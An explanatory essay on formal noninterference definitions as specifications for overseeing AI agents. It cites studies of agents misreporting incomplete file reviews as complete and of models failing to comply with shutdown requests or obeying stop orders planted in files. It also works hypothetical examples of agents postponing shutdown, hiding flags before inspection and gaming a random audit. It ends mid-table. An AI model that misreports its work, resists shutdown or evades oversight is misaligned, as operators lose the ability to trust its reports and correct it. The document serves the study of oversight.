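# Possibilistic and probabilistic noninterference as specifications for safe AI behavior

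## What it means for one party not to influence another

Noninterference is a family of definitions from computer security that make precise what it means for one party's actions to make no difference to what another party sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the original definition, for computers that many people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands don't affect what the second group sees. Later researchers wrote versions for machines that make random or unpredictable choices. Some versions compare only which outcomes are possible, while others compare how probable the outcomes are, and the same machine can satisfy one version and fail another.

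Several proposals for safe AI resemble noninterference. Under these proposals, an AI agent (a program that takes its own actions to pursue a task) should not make choices that affect whether people stop it, or should not sway the people who oversee it. If the resemblance holds up in the details of the definitions, four decades of work on noninterference offer ready-made specifications for such agents, meaning precise conditions that a system could be checked against.

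### A report and a stop button

Suppose an agent partway through a task chooses between sending its operator a full report of everything it did and a selective report that leaves out whatever might cause alarm. The operator reads the report and then either presses stop or lets the agent continue.

A definition of noninterference forbids a *source*, which is a party or variable, from influencing a *sink*, which is a set of observations or decisions. Security papers usually call the source High and the sink Low. Here the source is the agent's choice between the two reports, and the sink is the operator's choice between stopping and continuing. This influence should be forbidden because an agent that can keep itself running by choosing what to leave out has, in effect, made the operator's decision.

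Current agents often send selective reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. Most of these reports explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The experiment measured how often agents send selective reports, but not how much the reports influence a reader, because it had no operator who made decisions.

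A second flow, from the operator's decision to the agent's behavior, must stay open, because the agent has to halt when the operator presses stop. If a designer required the agent to behave identically whether or not anyone pressed the button, the button would have no effect. Proposals for agents that accept shutdown require this flow and also restrict the agent's influence on the operator. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tolerate attempts to turn them off and do not manipulate or deceive their programmers.

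The open flow can also be tested empirically. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded agent sessions at chosen points, inserted a stop request and noted what the model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests built from software bug fixes, 3.6% of those built from command-line tasks and 1.4% of those built from real developers' conversations. The models could check the operator's digital signature before answering, and in the developer conversations 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check. In 18.5% of the developer-conversation failures that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing, which is closer to confusion than to resistance.

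In tests without the signature check, the researchers also planted stop orders, which the agents should have ignored, inside files that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted orders, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. Gemini did better on genuine requests in the same command-line tasks, failing to comply 4.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Qwen. "A stop request must halt the agent" is therefore too loose as a specification, which must let the operator's request halt the agent but prevent the same words in a data file from doing so.

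All this means that a useful definition needs a direction, and some definitions of information flow lack one. In 1990 McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, made the point against a definition called nondeducibility. It counts a system as free of flow from High to Low if every possible state H of the one is compatible with every possible state L of the other:

whenever p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0, then p(H | L) > 0.

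This condition is symmetric in H and L, by the rules of conditional probability. It therefore cannot distinguish a leak of protected information from an audit log, in which a protected file records what ordinary users do. A working stop button would also fail the test, because an agent that halts exactly when told to is never running after a stop request. McLean added time to the condition, so that earlier High values may not influence later Low values but information may still flow freely from Low to High. This change suits the report and the button, because the report comes before the decision and the decision comes before the halt.

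### Traces and strategies

A system here is anything that takes inputs and gives outputs. Goguen and Meseguer included systems that are partly or entirely manual, so a person who reads reports and presses a button can be part of a system. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, count both humans and programs as users. In their model, an event is a single input or output on a channel. A *trace* is one complete sequence of inputs and outputs that a system can produce. A party's view of a trace is the part of it that the party can observe.

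The report-and-stop example has four short traces: full report then stop, full report then continue, selective report then stop, and selective report then continue. No single trace shows influence. If the agent sends the selective report and the operator lets it continue, the operator might have done the same after reading the full report, and only a comparison with the other traces can settle that. In contrast, a single trace can violate a rule such as "the agent never deletes a file". Security researchers use the term *hyperproperty* for a condition on a whole set of traces that no single trace can satisfy or violate alone. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives noninterference as a typical example. A log of what an agent did, however detailed, therefore does not establish that the agent did not influence its operator's decision.

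Parties also react to each other. A *strategy* is a rule that picks a party's next input from what that party has seen so far, and O'Neill and colleagues use an example from Wittbold and Johnson to show why it matters. In each round a machine does the following:

1. It picks a bit x, 0 or 1, in a way the sink cannot predict.
2. It shows x to the source.
3. It takes a bit y from the source.
4. It shows the sink "x xor y", which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

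The source can send the sink one bit per round through the machine because it sees x before choosing y. To send a message bit z, it enters y = z xor x, and the machine outputs x xor (z xor x), which is z. The machine looks safe because the sink never learns x, so whatever the sink sees, y could have been either 0 or 1.

Hiding the source's inputs is therefore not enough. O'Neill and colleagues instead require that replacing the source's strategy with any other strategy leave the set of views open to the sink unchanged. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, showed that for programs that make no unpredictable choices, it is enough to compare fixed input sequences rather than strategies. An AI agent working with a human operator seldom fits that case, because it reads replies it cannot fully predict and adjusts its next report to them.

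### Choices left open and choices with known odds

An unpredictable choice can be probabilistic or nondeterministic. A *probabilistic* choice has known probabilities, like the toss of a fair coin. A *nondeterministic* choice has several possible outcomes to which the model assigns no probabilities. For example, the designer of a system may know that the operating system can run its programs in several orders, but make no claim about how often each order occurs. Any outcome the model allows may happen, and the outcomes need not be equally likely or even have definite probabilities that nobody has measured.

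O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that takes a secret number from the source and shows the sink either 0 or 1, without specifying how the program chooses. If the finished program tosses a coin, the sink learns nothing about the secret. If the choice depends on the secret number, the output can reveal part of it. Both programs fit the original description, but only the first is safe. Replacing a system with one that makes some of its open choices definite is called *refinement*. Designs normally become working products this way, so a guarantee that refinement can destroy is weak.

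Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, call a definition "possibilistic" if it considers only what an observer thinks possible or impossible, and they judge such definitions too coarse for practice. Suppose the operator might stop or continue after either report, but is far less likely to stop after the selective one. Under a possibilistic definition, the choice of report has no influence here, even though it changes how often the operator stops.

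A modeler can treat a human operator's decision as either nondeterministic or probabilistic, and both options have drawbacks. A nondeterministic model assumes very little about the operator, but it doesn't include how likely each choice is. A probabilistic model allows finer comparisons, but the modeler has to get the probabilities from somewhere, perhaps from records of past decisions, and then rely on the operator continuing to behave the same way.

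### From keeping secrets to preventing tampering

Security papers mostly use noninterference for secrecy. The source handles secrets, the sink is whatever an outsider can observe, and the aim is to keep the outsider from learning anything about the secrets. In the report-and-stop example, the concern is instead that the agent's choice will change the operator's decision.

The same definition covers both secrecy and integrity, the term security researchers use for protection against tampering. Barthe treats two policies as instances of noninterference: secrets must not flow to public components, and untrusted components must not flow to trusted ones. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) describes the move from the first policy to the second as a reversal of roles, in which untrusted input has to stay off the trusted channel much as secrets have to stay off the public one.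 The definition has covered tampering from the start. In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, noninterference means that the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file cannot change what a given user reads from it.

| Reading | Source | Sink | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Someone who handles secrets | What an outsider can observe | The outsider learns about the secret |
| Integrity | Untrusted input | Trusted data or actions | The input changes the data or action |
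| Report and stop | The agent's choice of report | The operator's decision | The choice changes whether the operator presses stop |

The switch does not affect the formal definition, which does not refer to anyone's wishes. In the xor example, the source wants to get a message out and the sink may be glad to receive it, whereas an operator does not want a selective report to steer the decision. In both cases, the test is whether what happens on the sink's side depends on what the source does.

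Engineers already apply the integrity reading to AI agents, but they treat outside data as the source and the agent's actions as the sink. *SPA* (2026) states the rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs, and describes a system called FIDES that applies it. FIDES keeps a running label for the secrecy and trustworthiness of the material given to the agent's planner, and checks every tool call against that label. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, LLMbda, which has machine-checked noninterference proofs for a formal model of agent conversations and the code that agents generate. With the stop button, the agent is the source and a person's decision is the sink. Software can block a tool call that fails the label check, but there is no comparable safeguard between a report and the judgment of the person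 reading it.

Secrecy still matters. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, observe that noninterference splits into independent statements about secrecy and integrity, while the requirements of realistic systems combine the two. Their example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a flaw in the program lets him set his own bid to "Alice's bid plus one", so he wins by the smallest possible margin and corrupts the result using a secret he never sees. An agent that knows which parts of its work the operator plans to check is in an even better position than Bob, since it can write a selective report that the checks won't catch.

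Kanniwadi and Myers also remark that realistic systems typically violate noninterference. For example, an operator whose decision never varied with the content of a report would have no reason to read reports. Security designers therefore write exceptions into the policy. One kind, called endorsement, allows less trusted data to influence a protected decision under stated conditions. Such a route is generally called a *permitted channel*, and an accurate report is the obvious candidate here. Facts about the task are then allowed to influence the operator's decision, but the agent's choice of what to mention is not. This is hard to formalize because the facts and the choice arrive in the same message.

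### Three questions for every definition

A definition can make this distinction correctly and still be of little use to someone who builds or checks an agent, so we ask three further questions about each definition.

- Does it survive composition, so that when two systems each satisfy it and the outputs of one become inputs of the other, the joined system satisfies it too?
- Can anyone verify it, whether by a proof about the system's design or by tests of its behavior?
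- Does it survive learning under uncertainty, when training has produced behavior that no programmer wrote down and nobody knows the true odds of what the world, or the operator, will do next?

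## The original definition for deterministic machines

Goguen and Meseguer wrote their 1982 definition for deterministic machines, in which the starting state and the inputs so far determine everything that happens next. Determinism makes the definition easy to state and check. Researchers wrote most later definitions because many real systems are not deterministic.

### A machine and a separate policy

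Their model of a machine has five parts:

- a set of users
- a set of states, one of which is the starting state
- a set of commands
- a function *do*, which gives the next state when a particular user issues a particular command
- a function *out*, which gives what each user sees in each state

An agent and its operator can both be users of the same machine.

Goguen and Meseguer specify which influences are allowed in a policy separate from this description. The policy is a set of assertions that one group of users does not interfere with another. They complained that the literature offered many "security models" without explaining what a security model was. They proposed four steps instead: find out what a community of users needs, write those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. For the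 stop button, the policy can be the single assertion that the agent does not interfere with the operator. The operator can still affect the agent because no assertion rules that out.

Earlier work mostly described security through access rules, which list who may read or write each file. Rushby (1992) objected in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that a system can easily follow such rules and still be obviously insecure. Noninterference instead states the security goal without prescribing how a system must achieve it.

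### Deleting the agent's commands

Let w be any finite sequence of inputs, where each input is a user together with a command. Write see(u, w) for what user u sees once the machine has processed w from its starting state. Write purge(w, G) for the sequence that remains after deleting every input by a member of the group G. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w, G))

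for every input sequence w and every user u in G′. Here G is the source and G′ is the sink. This condition is *deterministic noninterference*: deleting the source's inputs leaves the sink's outputs unchanged.

For example, a machine might have two users, an agent whose only command is "postpone" and an operator whose only command is "stop". The machine starts in the state Running. We compare two versions, a delaying machine and a direct machine, which differ only in what "stop" does after a postponement.

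| State | Operator sees | Next state after "postpone" | Next state after "stop", delaying machine | Next state after "stop", direct machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | running | Postponed | Halted | Halted |
| Postponed | running | Postponed | Running | Halted |
| Halted | halted | Halted | Halted | Halted |

In the delaying machine, pressing stop after a postponement only cancels the postponement, and the operator has to press again. Compare these two sequences:

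- **"Postpone", then "stop".** The machine goes from Running to Postponed and back to Running, so the operator sees "running".
- **"Stop" alone.** The machine goes from Running to Halted, so the operator sees "halted".

The second sequence is the first with the agent's command deleted. The outputs differ, so the agent interferes with the operator. An agent that issues "postpone" before every press never halts.

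Many other sequences don't reveal the fault. For example, "postpone, stop, stop" and "stop, stop" both end in Halted, so a tester who always pressed the button twice before looking at the screen could miss the fault.

In the direct machine, the operator sees "halted" exactly when the sequence contains at least one "stop". Deleting the agent's commands never removes a "stop", so it never changes what the operator sees. The agent can still ask for a postponement, and the machine can record the request, but neither changes what the operator sees.

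The example also shows how access rules can miss an influence. Suppose each machine stores two flags, "halted" and "postponed". The agent can write only the "postponed" flag and the operator can read only the "halted" flag, so both machines obey the rule that the agent must not write anything the operator reads. The delaying machine still fails noninterference because the agent's influence passes through the operator's own "stop" command, which checks the "postponed" flag before setting the "halted" flag. Rushby showed that access rules can guarantee noninterference if the system meets some further conditions. One of them rules out this fault by requiring that, when a command changes a stored value, the new value depends only on values that the user issuing the command may read.

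Goguen and Meseguer also allowed narrower assertions. An assertion can name particular commands, so that the purge deletes the agent's "postpone" commands but keeps its ordinary work. It can also depend on what has happened so far. For example, it might apply only until the operator issues a "grant" command. In the sequence "postpone, grant, postpone, stop", the purge would then delete the first "postpone" and keep the second. This policy allows the agent to postpone the stop only with permission.

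However, no set of such assertions can require an influence to exist. If the stop button did nothing and the operator always saw "running", the machine would still satisfy noninterference. A designer therefore needs a separate requirement that "stop" leads to Halted.

The definition also applies only to what the model includes. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* lists the implicit assumptions: the starting state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through outputs. If an AI agent disabled the stop button before the modeled run began, the change would be part of the starting state, and deleting the agent's later commands would not undo it. If the agent could phone the operator, the call would be outside the model unless the designer included it among the outputs.

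### Checking single steps instead of whole sequences

The direct machine is simple enough that one sentence describes what the operator sees after any sequence of inputs. Larger machines are rarely that simple, and their sequences can't all be checked one by one. Even with two possible inputs, there are 1,048,576 sequences of length 20, and the definition covers every length.

In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) introduced *unwinding*, which replaces the claim about all sequences with conditions on single steps. They proved it for multilevel security, the policy that information may flow from lower to higher clearances but not from higher to lower.

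Rushby's version of the theorem uses three conditions. The person doing the proof first sorts the machine's states into groups that "look alike" to a given user u in the sink. The conditions are then:

- **Output consistency.** If two states look alike to u, then u sees the same output in both.
- **Step consistency.** If two states look alike to u, then the same input takes them to states that also look alike to u.
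- **Local respect.** If an input comes from the source, then the state after it looks the same to u as the state before it.

The theorem states that if such a grouping exists for every user in the sink, the machine satisfies noninterference. Rushby attaches outputs to commands, but the conditions here attach them to states, as Goguen and Meseguer did. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) showed how to translate between the two kinds of machine, including for proofs by unwinding.

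Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* gives a short proof by induction on the length of the input sequence. It shows that two copies of the machine, one processing the full sequence and the other the purged sequence, always end up in states that look alike to the operator.

1. Before any input, both copies are in the starting state, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds so far and the next input comes from the agent. Only the full copy takes a step. By local respect, its new state looks like its old state, which already looked like the purged copy's state.
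3. Suppose instead that the next input comes from the operator. Both copies take the same step, and by step consistency their new states look alike.

The claim therefore holds for sequences of every length, and output consistency then makes the operator's outputs equal.

For the direct machine, we can put Running and Postponed in one group and Halted in another. The operator sees "running" in both states of the first group, so output consistency holds. "Stop" takes both states to Halted, and "postpone" takes both to Postponed, so step consistency holds. "Postpone" never moves the machine out of its current group, so local respect holds. These three checks cover every possible sequence.

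No grouping of the delaying machine's states satisfies all three conditions. "Postpone" leads from Running to Postponed, so local respect requires those two states to be in the same group. "Stop" leads from Running to Halted but from Postponed to Running, so step consistency requires Halted and Running to be in the same group. But the operator sees "halted" in one and "running" in the other, so grouping them violates output consistency.

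Rushby also proved a converse, so failing the conditions is strong evidence of a real fault. If a deterministic machine satisfies noninterference, its reachable states can always be grouped to meet the conditions, by putting two states together when no further inputs could make the user see a difference. This guarantee covers only reachable states. Suppose the direct machine had a fourth state, Maintenance, which showed "running" and in which "postpone" halted the machine. If no inputs led to Maintenance, the machine would still satisfy noninterference, but a check of every state would fail there. Whoever does the proof would first have to show that the machine never reaches Maintenance.

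### Why two runs can refute the property

van der Meyden also gives an equivalent form of the definition: any two input sequences with the same purge must look the same to the sink. The two forms agree because purging a sequence a second time changes nothing. To refute noninterference, it is therefore enough to find two sequences that differ only in the source's inputs and give the sink different outputs.

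In a deterministic machine, each sequence has exactly one outcome, so a single run of each is enough to establish that their results differ. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses a class of conditions that two finite traces can refute, and deterministic noninterference behaves this way. Agreement between two runs proves much less, since another pair may still disagree. A tester must also be able to return the machine to the same starting state and replay the operator's inputs exactly. That is easy for a small program but much harder for an agent whose actions have already changed files or sent messages.

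Applied to the agent's reports, van der Meyden's form shows how strict the original definition is. Put the operator inside the machine and treat the decision to stop or continue as an output. A full report and a selective report are both inputs from the agent, so the purge deletes both and leaves the same empty sequence. Noninterference then requires the operator to make the same decision after the full report, after the selective report and after no report at all. This rules out manipulation, but it also makes honest reporting useless. (Policies that let influence pass only through an approved intermediary need a different rule for deleting inputs.)

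### When the same inputs can give different outputs

Suppose the stop button in the direct machine sometimes works at once and sometimes after a delay, for reasons unrelated to the agent. The operator can then see different outputs after the same "stop" command, so the equation in the definition no longer has a clear meaning. A tester might see "running" after "postpone, stop" and "halted" after "stop" alone, even though the agent had no effect. A pair of runs with different outputs therefore no longer refutes noninterference.

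In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) describe the original definition as "only meaningful for deterministic systems". Ryan and Schneider, in *Process Algebra and Non-interference*, explain that "the same output" has an obvious meaning when the inputs uniquely determine what the sink sees. Otherwise, someone has to decide when two systems with several possible behaviors count as equivalent, and computer scientists have proposed many answers. Ryan and Schneider suspect that no single answer is correct and that the right choice depends on the application. In *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, Noce (2025) says that any extension should, at minimum, be no weaker than the original definition when the system is deterministic.

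Current language models often don't meet the assumption of determinism. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why, even then, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one the model chooses.

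Besides batching, answers can vary because the server reuses stored computations from earlier requests with the same opening text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending every request alone and in a fixed order. Answers still varied with this reuse turned on, but repeated exactly, token for token, with it turned off.

These differences don't come from random choices, so a modeler can make the system deterministic again by including the stored computations in the state and treating the other customers who share the server as users. But then those customers interfere with the agent under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because deleting their requests can change what the agent writes. Engineers can remove the dependence on batches by rewriting the server's arithmetic routines, but they have no such fix for the operator, who may read the same report on different days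 and decide differently.

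## Definitions that compare what is possible

When the same inputs can give different outputs, a definition has to compare sets of outputs. *Possibilistic noninterference* requires the set of traces the sink might see to be the same whatever the source does. Researchers have proposed several exact versions, which differ mainly in what they count as the source's behavior: its inputs, the timing of those inputs, its inputs together with everything it sees, or its strategy for choosing inputs.

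### What the sink cannot rule out

Sutherland's *nondeducibility* concerns what the sink can deduce about the source. A machine satisfies it if, for every possible sink view v and every possible sequence i of source inputs, some trace gives the sink the view v while the source enters i. As Brackin and colleagues explain, the sink can then never rule out that the source did nothing.

McLean criticized a version of nondeducibility that compares the whole state of each party, because it does not distinguish the direction of information flow. A log that shows the source what the sink has done violates that version but not the one used here, which counts only the source's inputs.

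In *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) proved that when each party in a system acts at its own pace, it is enough to check whether the sink could have had the same view if the source had done nothing. This is close to Goguen and Meseguer's test of deleting the source's commands, except that the sink's view only has to remain possible.

A three-state machine from Woizekowski and van der Meyden (2016), in *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case*, shows how much nondeducibility allows. With labels added to suit an agent and its operator, it works like this:

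- The operator can inspect the agent's workspace, and the agent can tidy it.
- If the operator inspects first, the machine shows either "clear" or "flagged", and the result never changes afterwards.
- If the agent tidies first, every inspection shows "clear".

The agent can therefore make sure that the operator never sees "flagged", yet the machine satisfies nondeducibility. An operator who sees "flagged" can't rule out that the agent tidied once, or ten times, because all the tidying could have happened after the inspection. The operator does know that the agent didn't tidy before the inspection, but nondeducibility ignores when the source's inputs occur relative to the sink's. That makes it a poor specification for oversight, where acting before an inspection can matter much more than acting after it.

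### Adding timing, outputs and internal states

McCullough's *generalized noninterference* takes timing into account. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, states a version for traces written as lists of steps. Each step records what the source and the sink each enter and see, with blanks where nothing happens. For any two traces of the system, there must be a third that combines everything the sink enters and sees in one with the source's inputs from the other, all at their original steps. What the source sees in the third trace may differ from what it sees in the first two.

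Woizekowski and van der Meyden give a similar condition that is easier to apply by hand. It requires that the sink's view remain possible after a source action is inserted or deleted at any point. The tidying machine fails this condition because, in the trace where the operator inspects and sees "flagged", inserting "tidy" before the inspection makes "flagged" impossible.

*Separability*, which McLean introduced in the same paper, is stricter. The third trace must combine the sink's whole view from one trace with the source's whole view from the other, including what the source sees. The system then behaves like two unconnected systems, one for each party. McLean called separability "close to being an ideal security property for nondeterministic systems", but noted that it suits only systems where the sink can't affect the source.

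Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, give a system of four traces that satisfies generalized noninterference but not separability. The source and the sink each enter a bit and keep repeating it. The sink sees only its own bit, while the source sees the xor of the two bits. Generalized noninterference holds because nothing the source enters changes what the sink sees. Separability fails because the two views aren't independent: if the source enters 0 and sees 1, the sink must have entered 1. A working stop button also violates separability, as it did the symmetric version of nondeducibility, so separability is too strong for the report-and-stop example.

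McCullough's *restrictiveness* concerns the machine's internal states. Van der Meyden and Zhang define it by adapting the three unwinding conditions for deterministic machines. It must be possible to group the states so that:

- states in the same group show the sink the same output;
- an action by the source never moves the machine to a different group;
- if an action by the sink can take one state to a state t, it can take any state in the same group to some state in t's group.

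The last condition differs from the deterministic version because it compares where an action *can* lead. Brackin and colleagues use a version that also covers outputs the machine produces on its own. If the machine can send the sink an output from one state, it must be able to send the same output from any state in the same group, though its outputs to the source along the way may differ.

Their example of a machine that satisfies nondeducibility but not restrictiveness has a stop command. The source can send messages to the machine, and the machine can send messages to the source at any time. When the sink enters "stop", the machine reports whether the number of messages so far was even or odd. An extra message from the source doesn't determine the report, because the machine may send one of its own and restore the parity. The machine therefore also satisfies generalized noninterference.

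It isn't restrictive, however. A message from the source changes an even count to an odd one, so the states "even so far" and "odd so far" must be in the same group. But if "stop" arrives immediately, the machine reports "even" from the first state and "odd" from the second. The machine's own message can hide the source's influence only if it arrives before "stop".

Restrictiveness also rejects some machines whose source has no visible effect. Suppose an inspection can show either of two results. The machine normally picks the result at the moment of inspection, but an action by the agent makes it pick earlier. Both results remain possible either way, and the operator can't tell when the machine chose. This machine is separable if the agent can't see anything of the choice. It isn't restrictive, because the agent's action can lead to two states with different future results, and both would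 have to be in the same group as the starting state. O'Neill and colleagues make the same objection to a related family of definitions, which implicitly assume that users can observe a program's internal choices.

The four machines give the following results, using McLean's version of generalized noninterference.

| Machine | Nondeducibility | Generalized noninterference | Restrictiveness | Separability |
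|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying before an inspection | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Even or odd count at "stop" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Source sees the xor of both bits | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Result picked early | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Nondeducibility is the weakest of the four, followed by generalized noninterference. Restrictiveness and separability are both stronger than generalized noninterference, but neither implies the other. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argued for restrictiveness partly because connecting restrictive systems produces a system that is also restrictive.

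Nondeducibility, generalized noninterference and restrictiveness all agree with Goguen and Meseguer's definition on deterministic machines, so they meet Noce's minimum requirement for an extension. Separability is stricter even on these machines, since the xor system in the third row is deterministic and satisfies Goguen and Meseguer's definition but not separability.

### A source that reacts to what it sees

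None of the definitions so far includes strategies, although Wittbold and Johnson showed why strategies matter with their xor machine, which O'Neill and colleagues write as a short program called P1. P1 sends the source a bit x that acts as a one-time pad, a random key used only once to hide a message. One round of P1 has four possible traces.

| Pad bit x, shown to the source | Source enters y | Sink sees |
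|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For any sequence of source inputs and any sequence of sink outputs, some sequence of pad bits connects them, so P1 satisfies nondeducibility.

But if the source always enters the pad bit it has just seen, only the first and last rows are possible, and the sink always sees 0. If the source always enters the opposite bit, the sink always sees 1. The message exists only in the rule the source uses to pick y, not in any input or stored value in the program, so a definition has to protect the source's choice of strategy.

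P1 also satisfies McLean's version of generalized noninterference, which puts no limits on what the source sees. McLean notes that McCullough's original was stricter, because it allowed changes to the source's outputs only after the point where its inputs change. P1 fails the original because keeping the sink's view the same after a change in y would require a different x, and the source saw x before entering y.

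Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was *nondeducibility on strategies*, and O'Neill and colleagues adapted it to programs. Write views(s, t) for the set of views the sink might have when the source follows strategy s and the sink follows strategy t. The condition is that

views(s, t) = views(s′, t)

for all source strategies s and s′, every sink strategy t and every starting state of the program. In P1, let s be "always enter 0" and s′ be "enter the bit you were just shown". After ten rounds, s allows 1,024 different sequences of outputs, while s′ allows only ten zeros in a row. P1 fails.

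This matters for an agent that plans around what it learns. Suppose an agent has two files to review and properly reviews only one. An overseer checks one file at random and passes the agent if that file was properly reviewed. This is P1 in another form, with the overseer's draw as x, the agent's choice of file as y and the verdict as the sink's output. An agent that learns the draw before starting work can pass every time by reviewing the file that will be checked. The system still satisfies nondeducibility, because each choice of file is compatible with each verdict.

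A tester who fixed the agent's choices in advance would also miss the influence, because a fair draw produces passes and failures equally often against any fixed choice. The influence appears only if the tester lets the agent react to the draw, and it can be prevented by keeping the draw hidden until the agent has finished. Ryan and Schneider make the same point about encryption, where a user who learns the key only after sending the message cannot exploit it.

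O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that takes a number from the source, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise outputs 1 to the sink. The sink can't observe the loop itself, but the program fails the definition because the source can make the output 1 impossible by entering 0. An agent that could prevent an alarm from ever reaching its operator would fail for the same reason. If the agent could only delay the alarm, it would pass, because users in this model don't observe time. A delay can also carry influence, but the model would need clock ticks in the sink's view to detect it.

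Nondeducibility on strategies also depends on two modeling choices that can make it much weaker.

Whether a system passes depends on which strategies the definition compares. Halpern and Petride describe a system whose source has only one strategy, which is to enter 0 and then keep copying the sink's previous input. The system passes trivially because there is no other strategy to compare. A trained agent with fixed weights also passes, however it behaves, if a modeler treats its current behavior as its only possible strategy. The comparison has to include other strategies the agent might have followed, and someone has to decide which ones.

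The other is whether the source can count on acting in time. Van der Meyden and Zhang proved that nondeducibility on strategies is equivalent to nondeducibility on inputs in systems where each party acts at its own pace. Any action by the source might be delayed until after the sink's view is complete, so every strategy is compatible with the source having had no effect. The tidying machine therefore passes in this model, even though a quick enough agent can prevent every flag. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this problem because their programs wait for the source's input before continuing.

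### When a later choice breaks the guarantee

Even when the definition includes all strategies, a system can satisfy it while some of the system's choices are unspecified and violate it once they are fixed. The earlier program that O'Neill and colleagues call P3 takes a secret number x and shows the sink either 0 or 1, with the choice left unspecified. It satisfies the strategy-based definition because both outputs are possible for every x.

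Suppose x can only be 0 or 1. For each value of x, a finished version of P3 might always show 0, always show 1 or still allow both, which gives nine versions. Only the three that allow the same outputs for both values of x pass. In the other six, the sink can sometimes or always work out x from the output. All nine are refinements of P3 by the usual definition, under which a refinement may remove traces but not add any.

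Morgan calls this the "Refinement Paradox". It seems paradoxical because refinement preserves many other guarantees. If no trace of a design includes deleting a file, no trace of any refinement does. McLean explains that possibilistic definitions instead require certain traces to exist. The sink learns nothing about x from an output of 1 only because the same output could have followed a different x. Refinement can remove the trace in which that happens.

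The same problem affects a proof about a human operator. A model that leaves the operator's decision open after either report passes. But an operator who stops after every full report and continues after every selective one is a refinement of this model, and the agent controls that operator's decision completely. (Training can likewise settle choices that an agent's designers left open.)

### Two ways to survive refinement

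O'Neill and colleagues respond with *noninterference under refinement*. They suppose that a list of 0s and 1s is fixed before the program starts, and that the program reads from it to settle each open choice. For any fixed list, changing the source's strategy must not change the sink's views. P3 passes, provided its choice belongs to the sink's side, because the list determines the output regardless of x. The sink may still see different outputs in runs with different lists.

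A single list would not be enough. Suppose a program makes an extra, meaningless choice whenever x is 0, then chooses whether to send the sink 0 or 1. If the list begins "1, 0" and x is 0, the program uses the 1 for the meaningless choice and the sink receives 0, whereas if x is 1, the program skips that choice and the sink receives 1. The output equals x even though the list was chosen independently of x. O'Neill and colleagues therefore use separate lists for choices on the source's side and on the sink's side.

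This approach assumes that the lists don't depend on the values of variables or on anything else that happens during the run. The definition therefore excludes the problematic refinement of P3, in which the output is chosen as a function of x, and so P3 passes. The assumption may be reasonable when a compiler settles the choices in advance, but an operator decides after reading the agent's report, so the operator's choice can depend on what happened during the run.

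The definition also rejects some safe programs. Suppose we repair P1 by no longer showing the pad bit to the source. The source then can't predict the pad, so it can't control the output. But once a list fixes the pad, changing y changes what the sink sees, so the repaired program fails the definition. Protection that depends on a secret random choice disappears if we treat the choice as already made, so judging such programs properly requires probabilities.

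Roscoe (1996), in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, set the stricter requirement that the sink's view be deterministic. CSP is a mathematical notation for systems that interact by exchanging events. Ryan and Schneider describe a version by Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in which the modeler replaces the source with a process that may perform or refuse any source event at any time. The system passes if the sink's view is still deterministic.

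The argument takes three steps:

1. Every actual source is a refinement of the unrestricted process, since it makes some of that process's open choices definite.
2. Putting an actual source in its place therefore gives a refinement of the original combination, as seen by the sink.
3. A deterministic process has no open choices left to settle, so the sink's view must be the same for every source.

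For the same reason, refining the rest of the system can't break the guarantee. The condition can also be checked automatically, and it avoids the dispute over when two nondeterministic systems count as equivalent.

The drawback is that the sink can't observe any nondeterminism, even nondeterminism unrelated to the source. The table below compares the two replies with the original strategy-based definition.

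| Program | Strategy-based definition | Noninterference under refinement | Deterministic view for the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
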